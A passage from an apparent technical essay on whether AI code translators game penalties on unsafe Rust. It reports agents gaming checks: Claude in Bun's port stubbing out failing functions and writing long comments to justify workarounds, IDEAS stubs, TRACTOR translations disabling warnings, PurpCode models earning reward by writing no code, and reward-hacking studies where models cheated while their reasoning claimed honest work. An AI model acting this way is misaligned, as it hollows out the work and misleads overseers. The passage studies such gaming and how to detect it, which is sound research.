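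The gate was much less effective at producing a complete program, as the stubbed file-system functions showed. The researchers had deliberately left out the test suite, so the model got feedback only from the compiler, and Arvinte and Cornelius point out that stubs compile easily. The translation also compared the addresses of two values instead of their contents, so the result was always false. The gate allows this mistake because comparing addresses is safe Rust.

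IDEAS names reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the intended task, as a remaining risk elsewhere in its system. A single model call writes both the functions that convert data between C and Rust and the tests for them, so the model could write converters that do nothing or tests that always pass. A separate agent writes the larger equivalence tests from the C code alone, before there is any translation it could favour. On 68 C libraries, those tests covered an average of 88% of the branches.

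### Bun's stubbed functions

Bun's agents took the same shortcut as IDEAS when they had to make code compile. After porting the Zig files, they faced about 16,000 compiler errors and had instructions to get all the crates to compile. Jarred reports that Claude treated this as permission to stub out the functions that had errors. It also began to write long comments justifying its workarounds.

This case shows that an agent can satisfy an easily checked target by removing the work the target was supposed to measure. The target was the number of compiler errors. A stub has no compiler errors and no unsafe operations, so it would also satisfy a target based on unsafe code. But nobody trained the model on the error count during the port, so the case isn't evidence that an unsafe-code penalty leads to gaming.

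The shortcut was also easy to stop. Jarred told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and a few hours later the problem had gone. That rule depends on agents explaining their workarounds, so it would miss a stub without a comment. Bun's test suite was a stronger check because it was written in TypeScript and didn't depend on the port. Before merging, Jarred confirmed that the tests were running and that the agents hadn't skipped any.

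### How strong the evidence for gaming is

Evidence that translators game counts comes in three grades. The weakest is that a rewrite could lower a count without reducing the risk. Stronger evidence is that a translator has produced such a rewrite. The strongest would be that the rewrite becomes more common as a model trains on the penalty. The table includes only rewrites that meet the weakest grade, so it reports only the two stronger ones.

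| Change | Seen in translators' output? | Seen to grow under a penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Using `read` and `write`, or `wrapping_add` | No known case | No |
| Moving unsafe code to a helper crate | No known case | No |
| Removing `unsafe` from a signature but still trusting a raw pointer | Yes, C2SaferRust | No |
| Adding a safe function that nothing calls | Yes, a TRACTOR team | No |
| Leaving functions as stubs | Yes, IDEAS and Bun's port | Not in Rust translation |

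The cases in the middle column don't show that a count caused the change. C2SaferRust, for example, accepts a rewrite if it compiles and passes the tests, so that check didn't reward the unsound signature that Tadesse and colleagues found. Okhravi and colleagues saw a related change to a different measure, the number of Clippy warnings. Some TRACTOR translations turned off the warnings for an entire project, which lowers the count without improving the code. The researchers accept narrow exceptions that come with a reason, as in one translation that kept C's exact value of pi.

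No published experiment appears to have trained a translator to lower a count of unsafe Rust and then checked how it did so. The closest case is *PurpCode* (2025), which trained models to write secure code. At first, any answer without a security flaw earned 1 and any other earned 0. The models learned to earn 1 by writing no code. The researchers then changed the reward so that an answer had to contain secure code to earn 1, while a refusal without code earned 0.8.

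They kept a reward for refusing because a model should turn down malicious requests. The change reduces the incentive to avoid work but doesn't remove it. If insecure code earns 0, writing code has a higher average reward than refusing only when the model has more than an 80% chance of getting it right. The same problem could arise in Rust translation if missing functions are penalized less than unsafe ones.

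More general experiments on reward hacking give mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that reward hacking appeared consistently during reinforcement learning, across several models and settings. GRPO usually includes a term that discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. In these experiments, models trained with such a term still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A developer who relied on that reasoning could miss the cheating.

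Cheating was harder to produce in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*. Its researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, but reinforcement learning led to less cheating than they expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another. GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more readily in a different kind of training. The two translation papers used an older Qwen family and CodeGemma, so neither result is much evidence of how their models would respond to an unsafe-code penalty.

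Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment, training two copies of a model on the same programs and tests, one with the penalty and one without. At regular intervals, they could sample the functions whose count had fallen and sort them by what lowered it, such as a slice, a false declaration or a missing feature. If the share of disguised rewrites grew only in the copy with the penalty, that would be evidence of the third grade. Penalising one count and tracking the others would also give an early warning, since unsafe calls would rise sharply if a model swapped dereferences for `read` and `write`.

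### Why a flawed penalty may still help

A penalty that a translator can game may still produce safer programs on average. Suppose a translator leaves 100 functions like `take` unsafe when there is no penalty. With a penalty, it gives 70 of them slice parameters, hides the raw pointers of another 20 behind safe signatures in a helper crate, and leaves 10 unchanged. The count for the translated crate falls by 90, which overstates the improvement, but 70 functions are still safer than they would have been without the penalty.

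The 20 disguised functions are more dangerous than before, because they no longer carry a warning for callers. If each original function carries one unit of risk and the slice versions carry none, the total goes from 100 units to 10 plus the risk from the disguised functions. The penalty would increase total risk only if the disguised functions became more than 4.5 times as risky as the originals. If the translator repaired 20 functions and disguised 70, an increase of about 29% would be enough, since 70 × 1.29 is roughly 90 and the 10 untouched functions bring the total back to 100.

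There is some reason to expect the better mix. Models already write ordinary safe Rust for most contest problems without any penalty, so they may be more likely to use a slice than a false declaration. With GPT-5.4, RustPrint's translations contained very little unsafe code and passed 98.7% of the two sets of tests. Its agents had several other kinds of feedback, so the counter may not explain the whole result, but pressure on the count evidently didn't prevent working translations. But Tadesse and colleagues found that newer translators reduced some unsafe patterns but often introduced new problems.

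Even a penalty that helps on average can steer work away from the most urgent repairs. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) puts the repair of unsound functions first, but that step would leave the count unchanged, so the reward under the formula would stay at 0.5. The seven later steps would cut the count from 13,365 to about 4,000 and raise the reward to 0.85. A translator trying to maximize the reward would start with those steps, so a developer who uses such a penalty needs to reward soundness repairs separately.
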